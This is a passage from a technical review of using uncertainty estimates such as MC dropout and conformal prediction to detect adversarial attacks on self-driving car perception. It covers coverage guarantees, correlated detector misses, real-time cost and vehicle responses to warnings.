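Including the attacked frames in the calibration error would barely reveal model A's problem. If one frame in 100,000 is attacked, it adds less than 0.001 percentage points to the error. A low calibration error is therefore no evidence that an alarm will work. Low calibration error is still useful to a planner that weighs the risk of braking against the risk of continuing, because that decision depends on the actual probabilities.

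### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee than temperature scaling. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, whatever the model and however the data are distributed. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, describe the most common version:

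1. Hold back n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each example, calculate a nonconformity score, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Call it q.
4. For a new input, include every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A model that gives 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.30 to "cyclist" and 0.15 to "background" would produce the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. The size of the set measures uncertainty, and a planner could treat either label as a reason to slow down.

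Coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct label, is at least 90% if the new input is exchangeable with the held-back ones. The alarm threshold at the beginning of this section comes from the same calculation. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) stress in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the guarantee is an average over all inputs, so coverage may be below 90% for some kinds of input.

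The method also works for the positions of boxes, and TUQCP uses it to adjust uncertainty estimates for data shared between vehicles. Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested it on three driving datasets. One version gives every coordinate of a box a margin of the same width. Another makes the margin proportional to the model's own uncertainty estimate σ(x):

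predicted coordinate ± q · σ(x)

The target was 90% coverage for each of a box's four coordinates. In the worst case, the 10% of misses for each coordinate all fall on different boxes, so this target guarantees only 60% coverage of whole boxes. Measured coverage was 69–75%, and the proportional margins fitted the objects more tightly.

Ries and colleagues used one of the datasets, CODA, to test a detector trained on different data. Coverage was about as high as on the other two, but they had recalculated q using part of CODA. This shows that the method can work again in new conditions after recalibration, though a car that drives into fog has no labelled examples of that fog from which to recalculate q.

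Proportional margins give an attacker another target, σ(x). If q = 2 and σ(x) = 5 pixels, the margin is 10 pixels in each direction. An overconfidence attack that lowers σ(x) to 1 pixel cuts the margin to 2 pixels, even if the predicted box does not move.

### When the attacker breaks exchangeability

An attacker chooses changes that make the correct label look unlikely, so an attacked input isn't exchangeable with clean ones. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a study of network traffic, expresses the effect in one line. If F(q) is the share of inputs whose correct label has a nonconformity score of at most q, then

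F_attacked(q) < F_clean(q) ≈ 1 − α

The method guarantees no minimum coverage under attack. In the pedestrian example, an attacker who always pushes the probability of the correct label below 0.2 reduces coverage from 90% to zero.

Qian and Xing propose to attack the held-back examples too, so that q already allows for an attack. They tested this on standard image datasets with a coverage target of 90%, and counted 88–92% as acceptable. Each strength of calibration attack kept coverage within those limits for a range of attack strengths at test time, and stronger calibration attacks moved this range upwards. However, the engineer has to guess roughly how strong the real attack will be. If it is weaker than expected, the sets are larger than necessary, and if it is stronger, coverage falls short. Qian and Xing used a simple one-step attack for both calibration and testing, so a multi-step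 attack of the same size could do more damage.

Other methods guarantee coverage against every change up to a fixed size. They include a label if any input within that distance could have given it a low enough nonconformity score. If an attacker can change each probability by at most 0.1, the cut-off in the pedestrian example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the set becomes {pedestrian, cyclist, background}. This set contains every possible label, so it is safe but useless. Massena and colleagues say large sets and heavy computation are the main obstacles to using these methods. They reduce both by using networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input, which makes the worst case quick to calculate.

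Many of these methods are themselves Monte Carlo methods, but they add random noise to the input rather than switching off units. They typically average around 100 noisy passes. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, showed that a single noisy pass can be enough. If the noise has standard deviation σ, clean coverage is β, and the attacker can change the input by a total of r, coverage under attack is at least

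Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an engineer who wants 90% coverage under attack has to aim for about 96.3% on clean data. The noise must be new each time, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee.

This guarantee, which MC dropout does not offer, covers only changes of limited size. A printed patch or a replayed camera frame may change the input far more. An attacker can also try to enlarge the prediction sets until they are uninformative, which for a car would have much the same effect as an underconfidence attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this threat.

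Monitoring average coverage may not reveal an attack either. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models under pressure from unanimous wrong answers. When the pressure targeted questions on which the models had low confidence, coverage on those questions fell to 47%, while overall coverage stayed at 76%. Targeting the questions with the largest prediction sets, which does not require knowing the correct answers, cut coverage on them by 37.9 percentage points.

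In a car, attacked frames would be a far smaller share of the total, so the average could hide even more.

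## How much does it add once the first detector has missed?

A second line of defence matters only when the first detector misses an attack, so its value depends on how many of those attacks it catches. Researchers usually measure a detector's catch rate on all attacks, which can be very different from its rate on the ones the first detector missed. An uncertainty check that catches 80% of all attacks adds nothing if the other 20% include every attack that gets past the first detector.

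### The combined miss rate

Let M₁ mean that the first detector misses an attack, and M₂ that the uncertainty check misses it. The probability that both miss is

P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁)

The last term is the conditional miss rate, the share of the first detector's misses that the uncertainty check also misses. Subtracting it from 1 gives the conditional catch rate.

Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the first detector misses 100 and the uncertainty check misses 200. These totals do not determine how many attacks get past both.

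| Overlap between the misses | Attacks that both miss, out of 1,000 | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| As expected if the checks fail independently | 20 | 80% |
| Complete | 100 | 0% |

The second check can also add false alarms. If each check has a false positive rate of 1% and the car responds to an alarm from either, the combined rate lies between 1% and 2%. It stays at 1% if the same clean frames trigger both checks. More overlap between the checks therefore means fewer added false alarms, but also fewer additional attacks caught.

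An engineer could instead lower the first detector's threshold until its false positive rate reaches 2%. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, this would cut its miss rate from 10% to about 6%. An uncertainty check that raises the combined false positive rate to 2% is therefore the better choice only if it catches more than 40% of the attacks the first detector missed.

### Why misses tend to coincide

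Multiplying the two miss rates is tempting, but Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain why the product is usually wrong. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that checks A and B miss a particular attack x, and let Q_A and Q_B be their averages over all attacks. Even if the checks fail independently on each particular attack,

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

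The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Strigini mention experiments with separately developed versions of the same software in which the covariance was far larger than the product.

For example, suppose 80% of attacks are crude and 20% are subtle. The first detector misses 5% of the crude attacks and 30% of the subtle ones, an average of 10%. The uncertainty check misses 10% and 60%, an average of 20%. The share that both miss is

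0.8 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 4%

The two checks together miss 4% of attacks, twice the 2% expected if their misses were independent. The second check therefore catches 60% of the attacks that the first detector misses, instead of 80%. If attackers switch entirely to subtle attacks, 18% get past both checks.

If the uncertainty check misses 25% of crude attacks but no subtle ones, its average miss rate is still 20%, but only 1% of attacks get past both checks. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that components deliberately made different can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones.

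There are reasons to expect an uncertainty check to miss some of the same attacks as the first detector. If both use the same camera, a replay of genuine frames looks normal to both. If the first detector uses the perception model's internal features and the uncertainty estimate comes from sampling that same model, one manipulation of those features may get past both. A realistic forgery can also be hard for both to detect. Anomaly detectors and epistemic uncertainty are both meant to respond to unfamiliar inputs, so the dropout passes may agree on the very attacks that an anomaly detector misses.

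*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) measured this kind of overlap in detectors of AI-generated images. It tested ten visual detectors, six multimodal models specialised in image forensics and eight general-purpose multimodal models on 600 such images. At least three quarters of the visual detectors missed each of 314 images. The same was true of 217 images for the forensic models and 220 for the general-purpose models. If the three families had failed independently, about 42 images would have been in all three groups, but 96 were.

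But the overlap was far from complete. Ninety-four of the images got past all ten visual detectors, and the general-purpose models Gemini and Kimi recognised 45 (48%) and 32 (34%) of these. Designers need these conditional catch rates, but extra false alarms also limited the benefit of simply combining models.

### What makes the checks fail differently

A second check adds little if it examines the same evidence as the first, even with a different algorithm. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared tools that look for malicious software packages. Two tools that extracted identical features almost always agreed. Pairs of tools with different methods consistently did better than pairs with similar ones.

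Littlewood and Strigini recommend tailored diversity, which means making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. MC dropout might complement a detector of large image changes in this way, because dropout scores respond best to attacks that stop just across the decision boundary, and these need only small changes.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with two other scores in *A Few Large Shifts*. Recovery Testing tries to reconstruct a network's earlier layers from its last one and flags inputs with large errors. Logit-layer Testing looks for unstable predictions, as Monte Carlo dropout does, but it alters the image slightly instead of using dropout, then measures how much the output changes relative to the internal features. As attacks on CIFAR-10 grew larger, Recovery Testing generally improved while Logit-layer Testing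 often got worse.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, give another reason to expect the checks to complement each other. They class adversarial attacks as errors on data that resemble the training set, so they do not expect input checks to catch these attacks. Monitors that examine the model's internal values or outputs, including MC dropout, have a better chance. The researchers placed three monitors in series on a system that finds runways in landing images, but they tested the system with fog, blur, brightness changes and noise, not attacks.

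Separate models can also help. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a simultaneous attack on an object detector and a segmentation model. Both became much less accurate, but their outputs still disagreed enough for the consistency check to detect the attack. However, the attack maximised the sum of the two models' errors without trying to make those errors match. An attack that also tried to make them match might have been harder to detect.

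### When the attacker knows about the checks

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one. They ran three detectors together on CIFAR-10 and raised an alarm if any of the three did. Two were networks trained to recognise attacks, one from the image and one from the perception model's internal features. The third was Feinman and colleagues' density estimate.

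Without any detector, an attack had to change the image by 0.11 on average. An attacker who knew about all three detectors had to change it by only 0.18, which was still invisible.

He and colleagues also designed attacks against one detector at a time and measured how often those attacks fooled the others. The table shows the share of attacks that each of the others caught.

| Detector the attacker targeted | Caught by image-based network | Caught by feature-based network | Caught by density estimate |
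|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based network | – | 57% | 4% |
| Feature-based network | 49% | – | 8% |
| Density estimate | 79% | 82% | – |

These rates are the share of attacks missed by the first detector that the second would catch, when the attacker knows about only the first. Even in this case, which favours the defender, they range from 4% to 82%. Either network would work well as a second check after the density estimate, but the density estimate would catch very little of what either network missed. The figures come from at most 100 images, and none of the detectors used a dropout score, so they can't be used to predict how well MC dropout would do.

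Feature squeezing, which He and colleagues also tested, is more similar to Monte Carlo sampling. It runs a network on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. An attacker who knew about the defence defeated it on every image tested. On MNIST, this took an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 to fool the network when it used only the reduced-colour version.

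*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about combining weak defences, but suggests using many varied ones because sets of two or three are unlikely to work against every attacker. A car with a first detector and an uncertainty check has only two defences.

The newer experiments by Yun and colleagues show a useful but limited gain. They measured the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the system either flagged or still classified correctly. Against an attacker who knew the defence, and with a 5% false positive rate, that share was about 17% with either score alone and 34% with both, so about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded against the combined scores.

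If 83% of attacks get past each score and the misses are independent, 69% get past both, which is close to the measured 66%. The comparison is rough because the combined score has its own threshold, but it shows that even independent checks add little if each one misses most attacks.

A second check is more useful if evading it makes the attack harder. Yun and colleagues measured this by comparing the direction in which an attacker would change an image to strengthen the wrong answer with the direction that would lower the detector's score. A cosine of −1 means the two directions are exactly opposed, and 0 means they are unrelated. For images that already fooled the classifier, the median cosine was −0.76 for Recovery Testing. For Logit-layer Testing it was 0.09, so an attacker could lower that score with little interference to the attack. A designer could make the same measurement for a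 dropout score.

Researchers partly disagree about whether miss rates mean anything against a deliberate attacker. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies radio networks, argues that a monitor's errors are no longer random if an attacker can corrupt its inputs. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities because the system's owner still does not know which attack will come next. But they accept that the pattern changes once attackers find a weakness, because attackers may then exploit it repeatedly. A miss rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified kind of attacker.

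### Two staged systems

In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (FLAIRS conference, 2025), Tai, Al Amiri and colleagues presented a two-stage framework for monitoring vehicle vision. It combines MC dropout with one-class classification, which learns what normal data look like and flags anything different. They tested it with different noise levels and numbers of passes. With five passes, it processed 46.4 frames a second, but detection accuracy was as low as 61.5%. If half of the test inputs were anomalous, random guessing would give 50%.

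Overall accuracy does not measure how much one stage adds to the other. Two frameworks could both reach 61.5%, one because each stage catches different anomalies and the other because one stage makes every detection. Random noise is also a weak substitute for an attack, since nobody designed it to get past either stage.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) reports more about each stage of a three-stage detector. The first stage is a network trained to recognise clean images and five kinds of attack. It caught 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean ones. The system then makes ten randomly altered copies of each image and measures how much the predictions and internal features vary. A final network turns these measurements into a classification and an uncertainty score.

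The complete system had an ROC-AUC of 92.1%, compared with 87.5% without the first stage. This comparison shows what the first stage adds to the later ones, but a designer of a second line of defence needs to know what the later stages add to the first. The first stage missed 10.4% of attacks, and Boughdiri and colleagues do not report how many of these the later stages caught. It is also unclear how the first stage improves the result, because the published algorithm calculates the first stage's prediction but does not use it in the final decision.

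### Measuring the conditional catch rate

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by how much safer the system is with it than without it. For a second line of defence, this means comparing a system that has both checks with one that has only the first detector. A suitable experiment would run as follows:

1. Set both alarm thresholds on clean driving data, before running any attacks.
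2. Prepare several categories of attack, such as printed patches, spoofed objects and replayed frames. In each category, include attackers who know about neither check, only the first detector, or both.
3. Run both checks on every attacked input, even if the first detector has already raised an alarm. Keep the inputs for which the perception model's output is dangerously wrong.
4. In each category, count the attacks that the first detector missed (n) and how many of these the uncertainty check caught (k). The conditional catch rate is k/n.
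5. Run both checks on separate clean data and count the frames on which only the uncertainty check raises an alarm. These are the false alarms it adds.
6. Lower the first detector's threshold until it alone causes as many false alarms as the two checks together, and compare the miss rates.

Reporting each category separately matters because an average depends on the mix of attacks, which the attacker controls. Ferreira and colleagues similarly advise testing a monitor on every threat that a safety analysis identifies, since it may perform differently on each.

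The number of attacks that the first detector misses limits how precisely the designer can measure the conditional catch rate. Measuring a rate near 50% to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 missed attacks. If the first detector misses 10% of attacks, the designer needs to run about 3,850 in each category. The attacks should come from different scenes, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

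The designer should also calculate a single-pass uncertainty score for the same missed attacks. If it catches nearly as many as MC dropout does, the repeated passes add little.

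## What does sampling cost, and can it run in real time?

Computation time matters because a car keeps moving while its computer calculates an uncertainty score. MC dropout with T passes needs about T times the computation of a single pass. It needs only one set of weights and one training run, but its running overhead "can still be significant", according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*. A deep ensemble of K networks needs K passes, K sets of weights and K training runs. An ensemble of five therefore takes more memory than MC dropout, but it runs faster than 30 dropout passes.

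Energy use is roughly proportional to computation. Suppose one pass takes 10 ms on a processor that draws 50 watts. At 30 frames a second, one pass per frame keeps the processor busy 30% of the time and uses about 15 watts on average, ignoring idle power. Thirty passes per frame would keep nine such processors fully busy and use 450 watts.

Custom chips can reduce the time and power that sampling takes. In *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), a programmable chip ran three dropout passes about 4.5 to 13 times faster than a graphics processor and used over 90% less power. However, the networks tested were not perception models for driving.

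### The latency budget

Thirty passes of 10 ms, run one after another, take 300 ms. A car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time. A camera at 30 frames a second produces a frame every 33 ms, so only three passes fit between frames. To run all 30 passes, the computer would have to skip eight of every nine frames or be nine times as fast.

The planner can act on an ordinary pass after 10 ms, without waiting for the score. A later warning may still come soon enough if an attack hides a distant pedestrian, but a false obstacle could make the car brake hard before the warning arrives.

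### How many passes are enough?

More passes reduce random error. If the probability of "pedestrian" varies between passes with standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is s/√T for T passes, so halving it takes four times as many passes. Because s is at most 0.5 for a probability, when half the passes give 0 and half give 1, the standard error is at most 0.5/√T. It is much smaller when the passes nearly agree. For example, if ten passes all give probabilities between 0.9 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.016.

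An alarm usually depends on the spread of the outputs across passes, which is harder to estimate than their average. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the relative standard error of their variance over T passes is √(2/(T − 1)). The table shows both errors and the time T passes take at 10 ms each.

| Passes | Time in sequence | Distance at 100 km/h | Largest standard error of the average probability | Relative standard error of the variance |
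|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 ms | 1.4 m | 0.22 | 71% |
| 10 | 100 ms | 2.8 m | 0.16 | 47% |
| 30 | 300 ms | 8.3 m | 0.09 | 26% |
| 100 | 1 s | 27.8 m | 0.05 | 14% |

Experiments have nevertheless found little benefit from large numbers of passes. Carlini and Wagner saw little improvement above 20, and Grewal and colleagues predicted driving failures no better with 128 passes than with 32. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (Kose, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for detectors of faked videos, using variational inference instead of MC dropout. Going from 10 to 40 samples improved the uncertainty estimates only marginally. Average mutual information was 0.026 with 10 samples and 0.025 with 40, and accuracy stayed at about 97%.

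Those averages cover a whole test set, so random errors on individual images largely cancel out. An alarm that scores each frame separately can't average across images, so its scores may still be noisy after ten passes. Kose and colleagues also attacked a sampled detector and cut its average accuracy from 94% to about 1%. They report only accuracy for that test, so it is unclear whether the uncertainty rose.

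Extra passes help most when only a few of them disagree. In the earlier model of shifting decision boundaries, when an attack moved an image two standard deviations past the average boundary, 2.3% of passes still gave the correct label. The chance of seeing at least one such pass is 21% with 10 passes, 50% with 30 and 90% with 100. But if only one pass in 30 disagrees, the mutual information is at most about 0.15 nats, so the alarm would need a low threshold to detect this.

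### Measured speeds

Most published timings for embedded computers cover a single pass, so the time sampling takes has to be estimated by multiplying them by the number of passes. Several studies used the Jetson, a family of small Nvidia computers for robots and vehicles. *RAMS* (2026) tested a system that switches between perception models of different sizes, *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025) timed standard detectors, and *Trailblazer-F* (2026) timed driving models that plan a path in ten steps. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured a LiDAR detector on a powerful desktop graphics card.

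| Model | Hardware | One pass | Ten passes in sequence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest set-up in *RAMS* | Jetson Orin | 3.4 ms | 34 ms |
| PointRCNN, LiDAR detector, after optimisation | RTX 4090D desktop card | 38 ms | 0.38 s |
| YOLOv9-C, image detector | Jetson Orin NX | 150 ms | 1.5 s |
| Mask2Former, segmentation | Jetson Orin NX | 469 ms | 4.7 s |
| SimWAM, driving model, after optimisation | Jetson AGX Orin | 870 ms | 8.7 s |

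In the fastest case, ten passes almost fit in the time between two camera frames, but for the driving model a single pass takes as long as 26 frames. Desktop timings can also be misleading, since YOLOv9-C took 34 ms on an older desktop card and more than four times as long on the Jetson.

Latency also depends on whether the software uses the graphics processor. In *RAMS*, the best latency on a Jetson Orin rose from 3.4 to 128 ms when the models ran on its general-purpose processor instead. Smaller models are faster but can miss more. The medium model in that study found 2.4 times as many pedestrians and other vulnerable road users as the smallest one.

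For MC dropout, Hallyburton and colleagues report that their LiDAR visibility estimate runs more than 50 times a second, including data preparation. It is unclear from the main text whether that speed includes repeated dropout passes. If it refers to a single pass of just under 20 ms, ten passes in sequence would take almost 0.2 seconds.

### Batching and sharing layers

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many inputs at once. An engineer can therefore copy a frame T times, give each copy a different dropout pattern and process all the copies as one batch. Batching needs more memory for intermediate results, and it saves little time if a single pass already uses the processor's full capacity.

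Another saving is to run most of the network once and sample only its last layers. The total time is then

shared time + T × sampled time

If the shared layers run once and take 8 ms, and the sampled layers take 2 ms per pass, 30 passes take 68 ms. Running all the layers on every pass would take 300 ms. With the shared layers run only once, 12 passes fit between two camera frames.

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) combined both savings in an object detector for street scenes. An encoder extracts features from the image once, and a decoder turns them into boxes. The team sent five copies through the decoder in one batch with dropout switched on. For comparison, they trained an ensemble of five decoders that shared the encoder. The times below are for the decoder only, on a workstation graphics card. The quality score rewards correct detections and realistic estimates of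 uncertainty in labels and positions.

| Method | Decoder time | Parameters | Quality score on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million | 9.4 |
| Five dropout passes in one batch | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million | 18.9 |
| Five decoders in sequence | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million | 19.3 |
| Dropout with five different sets of queries | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million | 21.4 |

Queries are learned starting points from which the decoder searches for objects. Using five different sets made the passes more varied with almost no overhead. The ensemble took longer mainly because it ran its decoders one after another, rather than in a batch, to save memory. Sharing the encoder also kept the ensemble smaller than five complete networks, which would have had about 216 million parameters in total.

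These results are promising for everyday reliability, but Yang and colleagues did not test attacks. Sharing layers could be a serious weakness under attack. If an attack makes the shared layers represent a pedestrian as empty road, every decoder pass starts from the same false features and may reach the same wrong answer.

Engineers can also reduce the computation in each pass by using a coarser grid or storing weights with fewer digits, but a coarser grid loses detail and fewer digits can weaken a model's defences. In the LiDAR study by Hallyburton and colleagues, the coarsest grid had cells about 2.5 metres wide, so a pedestrian would fill only part of one. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, note that adversarial training loses much of its effect when engineers cut the precision from 32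 bits to 8.

### Sampling less often

A computer that needs 300 ms for 30 passes can sample every ninth frame. If an attack begins just after a sampled frame, the next score that could reveal it arrives almost 0.6 seconds later. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly 17 metres in that time. An attack shorter than 0.3 seconds could fall entirely between two sampled frames.

Predictions for earlier frames can also replace some of the dropout passes. The software shifts them to allow for movement and compares them with the current prediction. *U-SEG* (2026) tested this in segmentation and found that it sometimes matched MC dropout but could diverge from it, so it is not a safe substitute. The method was very good at revealing objects that appeared suddenly, partly because the test added unfamiliar objects absent from the earlier frames. A spoofed obstacle that appears suddenly might stand out in the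 same way, but a false object present from the start would not.

A third option is to sample only when a signal that takes little compute triggers it. If the signal triggers 30 extra passes on 2% of frames, the model averages 1.6 passes per frame. The car still needs enough computing power for the frames that trigger sampling, so this reduces energy use more than hardware requirements.

If sampling starts only on a signal from the first detector, the second check catches none of the attacks that detector misses. A different signal helps only to the extent that it responds to those missed attacks. If it responds to 30% of them and sampling catches 80% of that group, the second check catches 24% of the missed attacks. AdROD's on-demand mode starts sampling when a tracked object suddenly disappears, a signal that does not depend on an attack detector. Sampling a few frames regardless of any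 signal would give attacks that trigger none some chance of being checked.

### Scores from a single pass

Some methods avoid repeated passes altogether. In 2020, Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, named computing power and delay on embedded devices as drawbacks of sampling. They pointed to a method that calculates how dropout noise spreads through the network instead of simulating it. For one unit that adds up inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢ, each kept with probability q, the variance is

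q(1 − q) Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

This is exact for a single sum if dropout removes each input independently. Later layers require approximations because they combine correlated values and apply non-linear functions.

Distance-based methods, such as DUQ, measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Both limit how much the network's layers can distort distances, because otherwise very different inputs could have nearly the same features. They may still share DUQ's weakness to attacks that move an image's features close to those of the wrong class.

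Evidential networks output an amount of evidence, e_c, for each of K classes. The total strength is S = Σ_c (e_c + 1), the probability of a class is (e_c + 1)/S, and the uncertainty is K/S. With two classes, this gives:

| Evidence for "pedestrian" | Evidence for "background" | Probability of "pedestrian" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 18 | 0 | 95% | 0.1 |

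A single pass can distinguish an unfamiliar input, with no evidence for either class, from an ambiguous one, with strong evidence for both. But the network has to learn when to output little evidence, and an attack may make it output strong evidence for the wrong class.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared such methods on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The methods had to flag house numbers, pictures from 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and pure noise as unfamiliar. The table gives their ROC-AUC scores.

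| Method | Passes | Unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 1 | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| MC dropout | 20 | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Evidential network | 1 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Distance to class centres | 1 | 57.5% | 67.9% |
| Distance to nearby training images | 1 | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| Ray's combined method | 1 | 90.8% | 94.8% |

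Twenty dropout passes improved the average by less than one percentage point compared with using the largest probability from a single pass. Even that gain may not come from sampling, because the dropout network was also more accurate on ordinary images (93% against 87%).

Ray's method combines features from two layers, scales them to equal length and measures their distance from the class centres. A small network then combines this distance with two other scores. The plain version of the same distance did worst, so the details matter more than the general approach. Ray trained the small network on house numbers and noise, so the CIFAR-100 column is the fairest comparison. The study did not test DUQ, SNGP or DDU, and it did not measure running time or detection of adversarial attacks.

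In *U-SEG*'s segmentation tests, MC dropout and similar methods sometimes improved the results by more than 10%, but a single pass was best at predicting errors when the model also had to separate individual objects. No method was consistently best across datasets and networks, so an engineer would have to compare them on the perception model in use.

Savva and colleagues describe GuardAI, an EU-funded project that is developing defences for vehicles, drones and other devices with limited computing power. One of its methods, GUIDE, adds an evidential network to a trained model without retraining it. In tests on image classifiers, GUIDE accepted at most about 5% of attacked inputs and about 87% of normal ones. At 30 frames a second, rejecting the other 13% of normal inputs would cause nearly four false alarms a second.

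With C-EDL, another GuardAI method, the system accepted up to about 90% fewer attacked inputs. C-EDL compares evidential outputs for several altered copies of each input, so it loses some of the speed advantage of a single pass. The 60-fold speed gain that the project reports, including on a small Jetson computer, is for software that removes attacks from images, not for uncertainty estimation.

AEGIS also combines an evidential network with repeated passes. Replacing that network with an ordinary classifier cut the ROC-AUC from 92.1% to 85.8%. The full system reached 86.5% against combined attacks absent from training.

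Boughdiri and colleagues compare AEGIS with MC dropout and DUQ only by listing their features, so the results don't show which detects more attacks. They describe AEGIS as suitable for real-time use but have not yet measured its latency. If one run of the classifier took 10 ms, processing the original image and its ten altered copies one after another would take 110 ms, more than three camera frames.

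## What can a vehicle do with the warning?

A high uncertainty score indicates that a perception model's output may be wrong, but not why. Ferreira and colleagues list several causes of unsafe predictions, including unknown kinds of object, bad weather, faulty sensors and attacks. Any of these can make Monte Carlo passes disagree, and they can occur together. For example, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined altered stop signs with severe sun glare or fog. A high score in such a scene would not show how much of the uncertainty came from the altered sign and how much from the glare or fog.

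### Which responses depend on the cause?

Slowing down helps whatever caused the warning, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 35 metres from 80 km/h. Leaving a larger gap to the car in front also helps in most cases. Switching to another sensor works only if that sensor doesn't have the same problem. Radar can often see through fog that blocks a camera's view, but a coordinated attack may mislead several sensors at once.

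Handing over to the driver and stopping the car don't require a diagnosis either, but they carry more risk. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and that a handover can be hazardous when the driver must react quickly. At 100 km/h, a car travels 69 metres while a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. Ferreira and colleagues also note that most studies of monitoring don't examine what the vehicle should do after the alert.

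Other responses help only against a particular cause. Disconnecting a data link protects the car from another vehicle's false data, but if the problem is fog, the car loses a second view when it needs one. Software that removes haze may repair a foggy image, but it would leave an adversarial patch in place. Reporting a security incident also requires some reason to suspect an attack, because otherwise most reports would be caused by weather.

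Sensor data that could serve as evidence may be gone by the time anybody suspects an attack, so the car could keep the last minute of it in a buffer and save the buffer whenever the score crosses the threshold. For a Monte Carlo score, it should also save the random seed so that investigators can reproduce the passes. Ferreira and colleagues recommend retraining the model on flagged data. Engineers would have to check the data first, since an attacker could otherwise use false alarms to plant training examples.

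### Telling an attack from unfamiliar conditions

The uncertainty score alone is a poor guide to the cause, since random noise can raise it almost as much as an attack can. Where the uncertainty rises, and how quickly, may help identify the cause. Fog usually affects the whole image and thickens gradually, while a printed patch may suddenly affect mainly one object. Neither clue is conclusive, because a tunnel also changes the image suddenly and dirt on the lens affects only part of it.

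Wu and colleagues use a clue of this kind in AdROD's on-demand mode. An object that drives away or passes behind a lorry usually shrinks in the image before it disappears, whereas a stop sign with an attacker's patch on it can vanish at full size. The software predicts where the lost object should be and starts the extra detectors if it is still missing after three frames. With this setting, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames in an outdoor test with a printed patch. Starting the extra detectors after one missed frame cut this to 3.3%, but they then ran almost every time an object was briefly lost.

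If the extra detectors cannot recover the object for some time, the system issues a warning and switches them off. The warning can mean that the attack has succeeded or that there was never an object to recover, so even a defence built for one kind of attack can produce an ambiguous warning. Since attacks are rare, it seems sensible for the car to respond first in a way that suits every cause and diagnose the cause later.

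### The 2021 lane-centring system

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) built the most complete system of this kind by modifying OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their version uses MC dropout to change how the car steers and brakes under attack.

OpenPilot's perception model detects the left and right lane lines, predicts a path and gives a confidence for each line. The planner averages the lines and the path, using the confidences as weights. An attacker places a patch on the road that looks like ordinary dirt but makes the model misread the lane. The attacker can study the same type of car but cannot hack the victim's software. On a motorway, such a patch can push the car more than 0.735 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane, within one second.

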